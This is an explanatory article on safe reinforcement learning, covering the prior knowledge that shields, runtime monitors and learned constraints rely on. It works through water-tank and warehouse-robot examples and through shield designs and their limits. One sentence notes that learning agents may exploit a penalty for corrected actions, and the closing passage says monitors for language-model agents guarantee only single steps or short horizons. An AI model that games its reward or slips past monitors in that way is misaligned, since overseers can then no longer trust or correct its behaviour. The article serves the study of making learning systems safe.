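# Prior knowledge and learned safety guarantees: what shields, monitors and learned constraints each need and deliver

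## What does a safety guarantee have to assume?

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error but must avoid certain outcomes, either while they learn or afterwards. Researchers have two main ways to keep such an agent within bounds. They can write rules and a description of the agent's surroundings in advance, then build a component that uses them to check or block actions. Or they can let the agent learn its limits from experience by sending it a signal whenever something goes wrong. The first approach gives strong guarantees, but they hold only if the rules and the description are correct. The second requires far fewer assumptions, but its guarantees are much weaker.

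A guarantee in this field is a theorem that unsafe events stay below a certain level if certain assumptions hold. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of work in control theory and machine learning, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note that such guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem. Comparing methods therefore largely means finding out what each one assumes, which is made harder because papers use "prior knowledge" to mean several different things.

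### The learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the situation it is in (the state) and chooses an action (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which may assign probabilities to actions instead of fixing one. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

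The standard mathematical description of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

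Many researchers track safety with a number separate from the reward, called the cost, which the environment returns when something unsafe happens. Maximising expected reward while keeping expected total cost under a limit d is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). The alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each accident, but someone then has to choose the penalty, and if it is too small, the agent will cause accidents whenever the reward gained exceeds the penalty.

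As a running example, a warehouse robot takes 20 steps beside an open stairwell on each trip. A fast step sends it over the edge with probability 0.005, a slow step never does, and at most 5% of trips may end in a fall. The reward is for quick delivery, and the cost is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. If the robot takes every step fast, it falls on 1 − 0.995²⁰ of its trips, or about 9.5%. With ten fast steps and ten slow ones, it falls on 4.9% of trips, and an eleventh fast step raises this to 5.4%, so the best fixed plan has ten fast steps. Finding this plan requires the probability of falling on a fast step, which the robot may not know.

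### Four kinds of prior knowledge

The most basic kind of prior knowledge is what counts as unsafe, and it has two parts. The first is a specification, a precise statement of which sequences of events are acceptable. It is often written in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. Most of this literature uses only safety properties, rules that something bad never happens, because any breach shows up after finitely many steps and a simple state machine can detect it. These rules can depend on past events. Alshiekh and colleagues mention a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) requires an agent in the Atari game Seaquest to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, a rule whose state machine has 31 states.

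The other part is labelling, which maps what the system observes to the facts that the specification mentions. The rule "never enter the stairwell" does not protect a robot whose camera cannot tell a stairwell from a dark patch of floor. Proofs usually assume the labelling is correct, so a robot that mislabels the stairwell can fall down it even though the theorem is true.

A safety guarantee also needs a model of how the world responds to actions, though methods differ in how much they need to know. Alshiekh and colleagues need only a coarse, finite abstraction of the environment, provided it is conservative, meaning it allows for everything the real environment might do. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from known states and a known transition structure (which outcomes can follow which action) but unknown probabilities. *Robust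 Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) starts from sampled transitions and uses a set of probabilities that fit the samples.

How much of the model one needs to know depends on what one wants to allow. Knowing that a fast step can end in a fall and a slow step cannot is enough to ban fast steps. Permitting ten of them requires knowing that each has a 0.005 probability of a fall, or knowing an upper bound close to that. With an upper bound of 0.01, only five fast steps fit under the limit.

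The agent also needs a safe fallback. This can be a backup policy that takes over when the main policy is overruled, or an initial set of states or behaviours known to be safe. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, explain that an agent that has measured nothing cannot certify any state, so without a fallback nothing would constrain its first action. The starting behaviour can be useless for the task. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that barely moves. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the stronger assumption that at least one policy keeps expected cost below the limit, with some margin, under every version of the dynamics that their prior model allows.

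Doing nothing is not always a safe fallback, though. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* that some states that are safe in themselves lead inevitably to failure. A car speeding towards a cliff is still on the road, but past a certain point braking no longer helps. The warehouse robot avoids this problem because a slow step carries no risk from any position on its route. If a fast step left it with momentum, a switch to slow steps might come too late, and we would need to know where the backup policy works as well as what it is.

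The last kind of knowledge is how smoothly risk varies between similar situations. Without it, the agent can't infer anything about one spot from a measurement at the spot beside it. It is usually given as a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the safety value g can change with distance: |g(s) − g(s′)| ≤ L‖s − s′‖. If h is the lowest acceptable value, and the agent is confident that g is at least l at some certified spot, Murali and colleagues let it count a spot at distance x as safe when l − Lx ≥ h, provided it can get there and back through certified states. Suppose the warehouse robot scores floor grip, has established a score of at least 0.8 at one spot, and must stay above 0.5. With L = 0.1 per metre, it can count floor within three metres as safe on grip. If the true constant is 0.3, the wrong L has made that radius too large, because the guarantee holds only within one metre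 and grip beyond that could be below 0.5.

Murali and colleagues suggest that L is more intuitive to estimate from data than the alternatives. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) objects that this fails under hard safety constraints, because estimating L requires trials that must already be safe. The objection seems right wherever the data have to come from the live system. Simulators and old logs avoid the problem, but then someone has to vouch that the real floor is no more dangerous than the simulated one. L also depends on what is measured. Distance to the stairwell changes gradually as the robot moves, while "fallen or not" jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge, which no modest L can describe.

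A system can have one of these kinds of knowledge without another. Murali and colleagues imagine a Mars rover that knows exactly where each move will take it, has a safe place to start, and has a value for L, but does not know which terrain is dangerous. It learns this from noisy measurements, and their theorem guarantees that it stays on acceptable terrain at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the user picks. The warehouse robot could instead have the stairwell on its map but not know how often a fast step goes wrong.

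### How strong the guarantee is, and when it starts

Brunke and colleagues sort guarantees into levels. A hard guarantee means that the system satisfies the constraint at every step. The warehouse robot could then take only slow steps, because even a fast step that failed once in a billion tries would be ruled out. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a component enforcing a hard guarantee must block every action with any chance of leading to a bad state, and may end up blocking most actions.

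A probabilistic guarantee allows a breach with at most a stated probability. Brunke and colleagues apply that probability to each time step, while Goodall and Belardinelli apply it to the whole run. If the warehouse limit meant 5% per step, a robot that used its full allowance would fall on 64% of its 20-step trips (1 − 0.95²⁰). When the model is learned from data, the guarantee also depends on the sample. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues guarantee with high confidence that the agent meets its safety threshold. This confidence is the probability that their set of plausible models contains the true one. If an unlucky sample produces a set that excludes the true model, the guarantee can fail.

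An expected-cost guarantee keeps the average total cost below a limit, which is the constraint in a CMDP. If a failure that ends the run has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the average cost equals, or nearly equals, the probability of failure. Kushwaha and colleagues describe it as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. Discounting can understate the risk of failure. With γ = 0.9, a fall near the end of a trip counts for much less than a fall at the start, and the discounted cost of an all-fast trip is about 0.043. That is under a limit of 0.05, although the robot falls on 9.5% of such trips. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this problem by counting every violation equally, whenever it happens.

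Averages also don't show who bears the risk. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with showing that the best policy in a CMDP may have to randomise. The warehouse robot could choose at random before each trip, going fast the whole way 52% of the time and slow the whole way otherwise. It would meet the 5% limit on average, but anyone standing at the bottom of the stairs during a fast trip would face a 9.5% chance of the robot falling. When cost measures an amount, such as damage in dollars, a low average can also come from either many scratches or one rare disaster.

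The appropriate level depends on the consequences of a violation. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as in a car collision, and soft constraints for exploration in simulation or where the system can recover from a violation. Hard constraints require an accurate model and some tolerance for overly cautious behavior.

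When a safety guarantee holds is a separate question from how strong it is. Alshiekh and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as satisfying the specification during both learning and execution. Many algorithms for CMDPs do not meet that definition because, as Vignola and colleagues note, they ensure safety only at convergence and may violate constraints before then. A robot that starts out always taking fast steps and gradually learns to take ten loses about one trip in ten at the beginning. Those early losses hardly matter in a simulator, but with one expensive robot and people downstairs, they matter more than anything the final policy does.

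In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli vary how much of the model is known and hold the rest of the method fixed. With known transition probabilities, the safety constraint holds from the first episode. With probabilities estimated from experience, their theorem applies once the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, so the warehouse robot must take many fast steps beside the stairwell. With no model, the agent learns its estimate of risk directly, and the guarantee holds in the limit of learning. In a related trade-off, *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) bounds expected cost during training without a model, but the bound is only as good as a learned estimate of future cost.

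### What "no prior knowledge" usually means

As is typical, someone has supplied the specification, the labelling and a cost of 1 for each unsafe event in every version of *RECREG*. Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, set out to reduce undesired behaviour "without requiring any prior system knowledge". One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must become neither empty nor full, with a valve that must not change position twice within three time steps. Their method learns how the tank behaves, but the user writes the rule against overflowing, and the environment reports the water level as "low", "safe" or "high". Because the method starts without a model of the system, it reduces violations but does not rule them out. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) likewise acknowledges that a shield learned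 from experience cannot enforce absolute safety. Eisele and colleagues speak more modestly of "minimal domain knowledge", by which they mean a defined set of failure states and some initial data.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, try to have the agent learn the cost signal as well, because cost functions are hard to write. A complete one for self-driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and everything else a passenger might call unsafe. In their method, an evaluator, either a person or a program, looks at stretches of behaviour and labels a stretch unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. The algorithm copies that label to every state in the stretch and trains a classifier, which treats a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

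This classifies some harmless states as unsafe, such as a slow step just before a fall. The error is on the cautious side, because Chirra and colleagues prove that the ideal version of their classifier never underestimates a policy's expected cost. A policy that stays under the limit on the learned cost therefore also stays under it on the true cost. The proof assumes that the feedback covers every state and that the evaluator's marks are correct. The method still needs prior knowledge of what is unsafe, but that knowledge comes from the evaluator's judgement instead of a formula. The evaluator also gives these marks only after the robot has acted, when it may already have fallen down the stairs.

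The main families of methods differ in the outside knowledge they need. Shields use a model to look ahead and block or replace unsafe actions. Learned shields estimate that model, or the risk, from data. Runtime monitors check events against a specification. Learned constraint methods learn by trial and error to incur fewer safety penalties. Safe exploration methods expand outward from a safe starting point. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) observes that model-based safe exploration methods generally need both a coarse model and a backup controller.

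| Family | What counts as unsafe | How the world responds | Safe fallback | Smoothness of risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shield with a supplied model | Specification and labelling | Yes, at least a conservative abstraction | Computed from the model, given a safe start | Not if the model is finite |
| Runtime monitor | Specification and labelling | No | Only if it intervenes | No |
| Learned constraint method | Cost signal or evaluator, plus a limit | No | Usually none | Usually not stated |
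| Safe exploration from a known start | Safety measurements or costs, plus a limit | Usually, exact or with bounded error | Yes | Yes |
| Learned shield | Specification or failure labels | Estimated from data | Often learned too | Varies; often implicit in the learned model |

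## How does a shield block unsafe actions before they happen?

Engineers compute a shield in advance from a specification and a model of the environment. While the agent runs, the shield tracks events and determines which actions still leave a way to stay safe. In the method that Alshiekh and colleagues introduced for learning agents, the advance computation is a two-player game. Their running example, a hot-water tank, is small enough to follow by hand.

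The tank holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. While the inflow valve is open, 1 to 2 litres enter per second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre leaves per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent controls the valve and tries to save energy, so it has to learn how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level.

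### From a rule to a game

The first step is to write the rules in temporal logic. The rule that an opened valve stays open for three seconds becomes

G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second. So if the valve is closed now and open one second later, it must also be open two and three seconds from now.

A standard algorithm turns such formulas into a safety automaton, a state machine that reads one event per step and stores only as much of the past as the rule requires. For the valve, it stores the current setting and how many more seconds that setting must last. If the agent closes the valve one second after opening it, the automaton moves to an error state. A run satisfies the rule if it never reaches the error state.

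The abstraction of the environment is a second state machine, which describes how the water level can change. The level rises by 0 to 2 litres each second when the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre when it is closed. The abstraction contains no probabilities, and it omits the heater because the heater doesn't affect safety.

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two machines into a game in which each position pairs a state from one machine with a state from the other. The tank game has 602 positions. At each turn, the environment can produce any observation the abstraction permits, and the agent then chooses an action. The agent loses if the safety automaton reaches its error state.

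*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review in *Communications of the ACM*, calls a state dangerous if the environment can force a safety violation from it whatever the agent does. An algorithm finds these states by working backwards. It starts with the set of unsafe states, adds every state where each available action could lead to a state already in the set, and repeats until there are none left to add.

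With levels measured in whole litres, a level of 100 is unsafe because the tank could overflow. If the valve must stay open for one more second, 98 is dangerous, because 2 litres may flow in and none flow out. If it must stay open for two more seconds, 96 is dangerous for the same reason. Opening a closed valve at 94 litres could bring the tank to 96 with two seconds still to go, so the shield blocks opening at 94 and above. Being at 94 litres with the valve closed is not itself dangerous, since the agent can leave it closed.

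At the low end, the tank could lose 3 litres after the valve closes before it may open again. The shield therefore allows the agent to close the valve only when the tank holds at least 4 litres. If the level then drops to 1 litre, the agent can reopen the valve, and at least as much water will come in as goes out. A monitor without look-ahead would detect the problem only when the tank was already overflowing or dry.

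The states that are not dangerous make up the winning region. In each of these states, the agent has at least one action that keeps it inside the region whatever the environment does next. The shield allows exactly those actions, so the agent always has an allowed action.

### Minimum interference, and what happens when the model is wrong

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, since a shield that kept the valve in one position forever, or blocked every action that might worry a cautious engineer, would be useless. For every action the shield blocks, they construct an environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, in which that action creates a non-zero probability of a breach whatever the agent does afterwards. No shield with the same knowledge could therefore allow the action and keep the guarantee.

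This minimum is relative to the abstraction, though, so a loose model reduces performance even when it is correct. If the real inflow never exceeded 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 94, 95 or 96 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it.

An incorrect model is worse. Suppose a burst pipe drains 5 litres in one second, which the abstraction rules out. The game then moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state, where the agent has won and every action counts as acceptable. In a running system, the shield therefore stops blocking actions as soon as its model turns out to be wrong. The proof allows this because the theorem covers only environments that match the abstraction. An engineer would want to connect the paradise state to an alarm or a backup policy.

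### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can use the winning region in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces only unsafe choices with safe ones. At 95 litres with the valve closed, a pre-shield would offer only "keep closed", while a post-shield would keep the valve closed if the agent chose "open".

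Pre-shields are simple to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, and according to the review, several common algorithms have versions that do. Post-shields need no cooperation from the agent, so they also work on a policy that has finished training. If the agent ranks its actions, the post-shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

When a post-shield replaces an action the agent proposed, designers must decide what the agent should learn from that proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the proposal or giving it the reward that the substitute action earned. Punishment discourages unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. If the proposal gets the substitute's reward, the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

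Learning algorithms that converge without a shield also converge with one, because the shield and the environment together form another Markov decision process. The argument requires that the agent see both the shield's state and the environment's, and that the rule for choosing substitute actions stay fixed during learning.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated domains. In a 9×9 grid, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. In a 15×9 grid, it had to avoid a moving opponent. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for the first grid and 0.6 seconds for the second. Only the unshielded robots had episodes with negative total reward, and in the smaller grid a large penalty for accidents kept the unshielded robot from reaching the best score. In the larger grid, only a shielded robot that ranked three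 actions and received no penalty for the shield's corrections found the optimal path.

A simulated car learned to drive around a block with a shield whose only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both learned an optimal policy, but the shielded agents did so much sooner. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the agent's score about the same.

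These results show that a shield doesn't have to slow learning down and can speed it up. They are weaker evidence about how hard shields are to build, because the abstractions of the two grids were exact, and in Seaquest the shield read its inputs directly from the simulator while the agent saw only the screen. A real submarine would need sensors to provide those inputs.

### When some risk is acceptable

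The water-tank shield gives a hard guarantee without considering how likely events are. If the transition probabilities are known, a shield can instead calculate the risk of each action and compare it with a threshold ε. The review defines an action as safe if, after taking it, the agent could still keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps at or below ε. The horizon h might be the length of a mission or the life of a battery. Without a finite horizon, even a tiny recurring risk makes failure nearly certain over a long enough run.

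The calculation works backwards, as in the game, but with probabilities. Let V_h(s) be the lowest achievable probability of failure within h steps from state s. It is 1 for an unsafe state, and for any other state V₀ is 0. For each further step,

V_h(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{h−1}(s′).

The sum for an action a is its risk, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. This calculation assumes the probabilities are known, though other shields estimate them from data.

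The review tests this on a simulated drone that delivers packages between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind pushes it off course. The horizon is 20 steps. With ε = 0, which allows no risk, the drone learned to fly all the way around the buildings. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between them, slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone. The drones with these two settings learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one with ε = 0.

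The definition has a serious gap, as the warehouse robot example shows. A fast step has a 0.5% chance of a fall, and the robot could choose only slow steps afterwards, so the risk of that action is 0.5%. The shield allows it because this is well under the 5% limit. At the next step, the shield calculates the risk afresh and gets the same answer. A robot that takes 20 fast steps on each trip falls on 9.5% of its trips, even though the shield approved every action.

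To enforce the limit over the whole trip, the shield has to track how much risk the robot has already taken. A shield that counts fast steps allows ten, for a total risk of 4.9%, and blocks the eleventh. Splitting the limit evenly across the 20 steps makes tracking unnecessary, but it allows only 0.25% per step. A single fast step is riskier than that, so the robot would have to go slowly all the way.

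The review acknowledges this gap and accepts it, arguing that shields with memory tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of past risks even when nothing went wrong. Accepting the gap seems reasonable if ε is a rough setting for caution, but it is a poor choice if someone has promised that at most 5% of trips will end in a fall.

Another common design, the δ-shield, compares an action's risk with that of the safest action available. Heck and colleagues show that it does not bound the total risk either, and they call its parameter δ hard to tune. In the warehouse, tuning is hard because a slow step has zero risk. Any multiple of zero is zero, so a δ-shield based on ratios blocks every fast step for any positive δ and none for δ = 0.

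Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can always keep total risk under a limit without ever interfering with a safe policy. Suppose a dispatcher sends the robot to an east or a west stairwell with equal probability. A robot that hurries the whole way in the east and goes slowly in the west falls on 4.8% of trips, which is within the limit. Hurrying only in the west is also within the limit, but a robot that hurries in both falls on 9.5% of trips, which exceeds it. The shield has data only on the current trip, not on what the robot would have done in the other stairwell. Allowing hurrying in both stairwells would therefore let a robot exceed the limit, while blocking it in either would interfere with a safe policy.

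The solution is to give up some of one property or the other. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it cannot see, so it would allow the warehouse robot to take fast steps only after ten slow ones. In experiments by Heck and colleagues, pessimistic shields allowed the same actions as shields that tolerate no risk. An optimistic shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weak because it can let the robot hurry at both stairwells.

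The recommended design, a saturated shield, starts with a set of allowed policies, such as hurrying only in the east, and extends it until nothing more fits under the limit. The shield is built up from recorded histories, either in advance or while the shielded agent runs. The resulting shields stay within the limit at every stage and allow significantly more than the other safe designs, but a permissive shield may need a very large collection of histories.

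### Masking, replacement and projection

Many robots choose from a continuous range of actions instead of a short list. Suppose the warehouse robot can choose any speed up to 2 metres per second, and the shield classifies anything above 1 as unsafe near a corner. Masking limits the robot's choice there to speeds from 0 to 1. Replacement swaps an unsafe choice for a random safe speed or a fixed fallback, such as stopping. Projection swaps it for the closest safe speed, so a command of 1.8 becomes 1.

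*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must hover at a fixed point. The quadrotor faced random disturbances of bounded size. All three methods used the same safe set, a region where some action can always keep the system from leaving, despite any disturbance within the bound. Before each step, the shield checked whether every state the action could lead to was in that region. The team trained five combinations of learning algorithm and action type, with ten random seeds each.

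No shielded agent violated the safety rules in any configuration. After training, three of the unshielded quadrotor agents still had violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96, but another, which chose from a discrete set of actions, had learned to avoid all violations. The table gives the average reward over 30 test episodes for three of the five combinations, and values closer to zero are better. TD3 and PPO are widely used learning algorithms.

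| Algorithm | No shield | Masking | Replacement with a random safe action | Projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performed best on average over the five combinations and is the easiest to implement for continuous actions. But masking did best with TD3 and projection with continuous PPO, and the PPO results varied enough between runs that I would not give much weight to the smaller differences. Their version of continuous masking also requires the safe actions to form a box centred in the full range of actions, which puts it at a disadvantage when the safe actions have another shape.

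Projection had a more consistent weakness. With a fourth algorithm, SAC, the shield changed 52% of the agent's actions under projection and 5% under replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is because projection picks the closest safe action, which lies on the edge of the safe set. From there, the agent often has few safe actions at the next step, and after a few unsafe proposals in a row it can have almost none. Small numerical errors at the edge can also make the projection unsolvable, so it needs a fallback.

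### How correction distorts learning

An agent learns from a record of its actions and rewards. When a shield replaces an unsafe action, the reward can be credited either to the action the agent proposed or to the one the shield executed. The review advises crediting the executed action, which is the one that actually happened. In the quadrotor experiment with discrete PPO and random replacement, however, agents that learned this way scored −0.42, and the shield had to intervene in 82% of steps. Agents that credited the reward to their own proposal scored −0.13, with interventions in 2% of steps. With an added penalty for each unsafe proposal, they scored −0.11 and almost never needed the shield.

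Krasowski and colleagues' explanation is that PPO assumes its data come from its current policy, but the shield's substitute actions do not. SAC can learn from actions chosen by another policy, and it scored −0.15 under all three schemes. Krasowski and colleagues generally recommend the penalty but warn that agents may exploit it. In Alshiekh and colleagues' 15×9 grid, penalties for corrected actions were associated with worse paths, so the advice may not apply to every task.

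Projection also causes what Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing, where the shield turns different unsafe actions into the same safe one. Suppose the best speed for the warehouse robot at the corner is 0.7, and it currently proposes 1.5. The shield reduces this to 1, as it would 1.4 or 1.6, so all three proposals earn the same reward. Most algorithms for continuous actions improve a policy by estimating which small change would raise the reward. Here no small change affects the reward, so the robot can stay stuck at 1.5.

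Markgraf and colleagues show the effect on a quadrotor. After 50 updates, the policy still proposed unsafe actions, and projecting them did not produce the best safe action. The paper compares training with the projection as part of the environment, where the agent has to infer its effect from experience, and as the last layer of the policy, where the algorithm can calculate its effect exactly. Both setups have the same optimal value in theory. In the experiments, aliasing did more harm when the projection was part of the policy, because the exact calculation gives a slope of zero in the direction of the correction. When the projection is part of the environment, errors in the agent's learned estimate of future reward can accidentally produce a nonzero slope in that direction.

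The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, w‖u − u′‖², where u is the proposed action, u′ is the executed action and w is a weight. For the robot, the penalty is 0.25w for a proposal of 1.5 and 0.16w for 1.4, so it now has an incentive to propose lower speeds. Once the proposals fall below 1, the penalty vanishes and the robot can learn to choose 0.7 from the ordinary reward. With penalties adapted to each setup, projection inside the policy performed as well as or better than projection in the environment across a range of tasks.

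### Large state spaces

Solving a safety game takes time proportional to the size of the game, which is fast, but the game grows multiplicatively. A warehouse floor of 100 by 100 cells gives the robot 10,000 possible positions. Adding one person who can stand in any cell makes 100 million combinations, and a second person makes a trillion. According to the review, current methods can handle billions of states. Rules also enlarge the game, because each state of the safety automaton pairs with each state of the abstraction.

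A shield is much easier to compute if it leaves out everything irrelevant to safety. The drone's shield needs neither the temperature nor the delivery address, and the car's shield in the original experiments took only 2 seconds to compute because it tracked so little. But two people walking near a stairwell are relevant, and leaving them out would lose the guarantee about them. Continuous systems have the same difficulty. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one widely used exact method becomes infeasible beyond about four state dimensions, but their planar quadrotor needs six. Methods that track simpler shapes scale better but may classify safe actions as unsafe.

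Someone also has to produce the model. In their review, Krasowski and colleagues describe work by Nathan Fulton and André Platzer in which a program generates candidate models and a monitor checks them against the system's behaviour. The guarantee holds as long as at least one candidate is correct throughout. Engineers can also test whether a simplified model covers all the behaviour they have recorded from the real system, but the system may also behave in ways they never recorded. The review, published in *Communications of the ACM* eight years after the first shields for learning agents, still lists how to obtain a reliable model among the open questions. It calls the recent applications to robots and self-driving cars first steps.

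### Hidden states

So far, the system's state has always been known. When it isn't, the shield can allow only actions that are safe in every state that fits the observations. Suppose the warehouse robot has just restarted and could be in either of two corridors that look the same, one with the stairwell on the left and the other with it on the right. Either turn could take it into the stairwell, so the shield has to block both until the robot's sensors pick up something that tells the corridors apart.

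In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr and colleagues (2023) build shields for agents that can't fully observe their state. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are, because the shield only keeps a list of the states the agent might be in. After each action, it adds every state that a possible transition could have led to and removes those that contradict the new observation. An action is acceptable only if it is safe from every state on the list. A one-in-a-million transition affects the list as much as a likely one, so the method suits rules that allow no risk.

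The lists make the growth problem worse, because a robot with only 20 possible positions has more than a million possible lists. For partially observable problems in general, computing a policy is hard and sometimes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. According to the review, conservative shields, which may block some safe actions, are still feasible for non-trivial examples and can speed up learning.

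These shields can handle missing information but not wrong labels, because a wrong label can make the shield remove the true state from its list. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the perception system to have its own verified error bounds, which is a hard condition to meet for a neural network that interprets camera images.

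## What can a monitor guarantee without a model of the environment?

A runtime monitor checks the events of a running system one by one against a specification, a technique called runtime verification. It needs a specification and a labelling, but no model of how the environment responds to actions, because it checks only what has already happened. Engineers can therefore attach monitors to systems that nobody knows how to model, but the guarantee is weaker than that of a shield, which uses a model to predict what could happen next.

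### Three verdicts

A rule usually concerns a whole run, but a monitor has observed only the beginning of one. Monitors therefore return one of three verdicts, which *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) defines in terms of every way the events could continue. The verdict is "satisfied" if all continuations obey the rule, "violated" if all of them break it, and "undecided" otherwise.

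*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that authentication must come before data access. Suppose a program connects to a database, authenticates and then reads a customer record. After the connection, the verdict is "undecided", because the program could still authenticate first or access data first. After the authentication, it is "satisfied", because no later event can put a data access before it. If the program had read the record straight after connecting, the verdict would have been "violated", and authenticating afterwards would not change that. The "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are final, and *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) calls the corresponding monitor states trap states.

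A stricter rule might require a fresh authentication after every logout. The monitor for that rule never reaches "satisfied", because the program could always log out and read another record later. The same is true of "never enter the stairwell". For rules like these, a monitor can at best report that no violation has occurred so far.

*A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes how software can build such monitors automatically from two state machines, one for the rule and one for its negation. The monitor outputs "violated" when no continuation of the record can satisfy the rule, and "satisfied" when no continuation can satisfy the negation. The monitor's size can be doubly exponential in the length of the rule, though the simple authentication rule needs only three states. A monitor is useless for rules that no finite record can confirm or refute, such as the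 requirement in *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) that a drone reach and leave its destination infinitely often.

A monitor depends on accurate labelling as much as a shield does. If a log records data reads and harmless status checks under the same name, the monitor cannot determine whether an unauthenticated call broke the rule. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases, including one for when nothing the monitor could observe later would settle the question.

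### What stopping a program can enforce

Some monitors can also intervene, for example by ending the program just before it reads the record. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and terminate it. Such a monitor sees a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. That excludes general bans on information leaks, because whether one variable reveals another depends on other possible runs. The monitor also cannot allow a run that has broken the rule to continue because a later step might make up for it, and it has to reject any bad run after finitely many steps. Rules that meet all these conditions are safety properties, so this kind of monitor can enforce only safety properties.

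Monitors that work by stopping the program still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds. This is a safety property because any breach shows up after a finite time, but stopping the program cannot prevent the breach because time keeps passing. If the limit counted program steps instead of seconds, stopping the program would work. Basin et al. (2012) refine this analysis by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

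In physical systems, a monitor can observe many events but cannot prevent them. Suppose the car in the earlier cliff example is travelling at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from the edge, driving on for another second does not break a rule against crossing the edge. But the car is then only 30 metres away, and even with full braking it goes over two seconds later at 10 metres per second.

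During those two seconds the monitor's verdict is still "undecided", because it treats every sequence of events as a possible continuation, including one in which the car stops instantly. Only a model of the car could rule that out. A shield that had solved the safety game would have blocked the extra second of driving. Engineers could instead give the monitor a stricter rule, that a car at speed v must always stay at least v² / (2 × 5) metres from the edge. This would work, but the 5 is the car's braking deceleration, so they would have put the model into the specification. Monitors for language-model agents have a similar weakness. Dantas and colleagues report that the guarantees of these monitors cover only single steps or short horizons.

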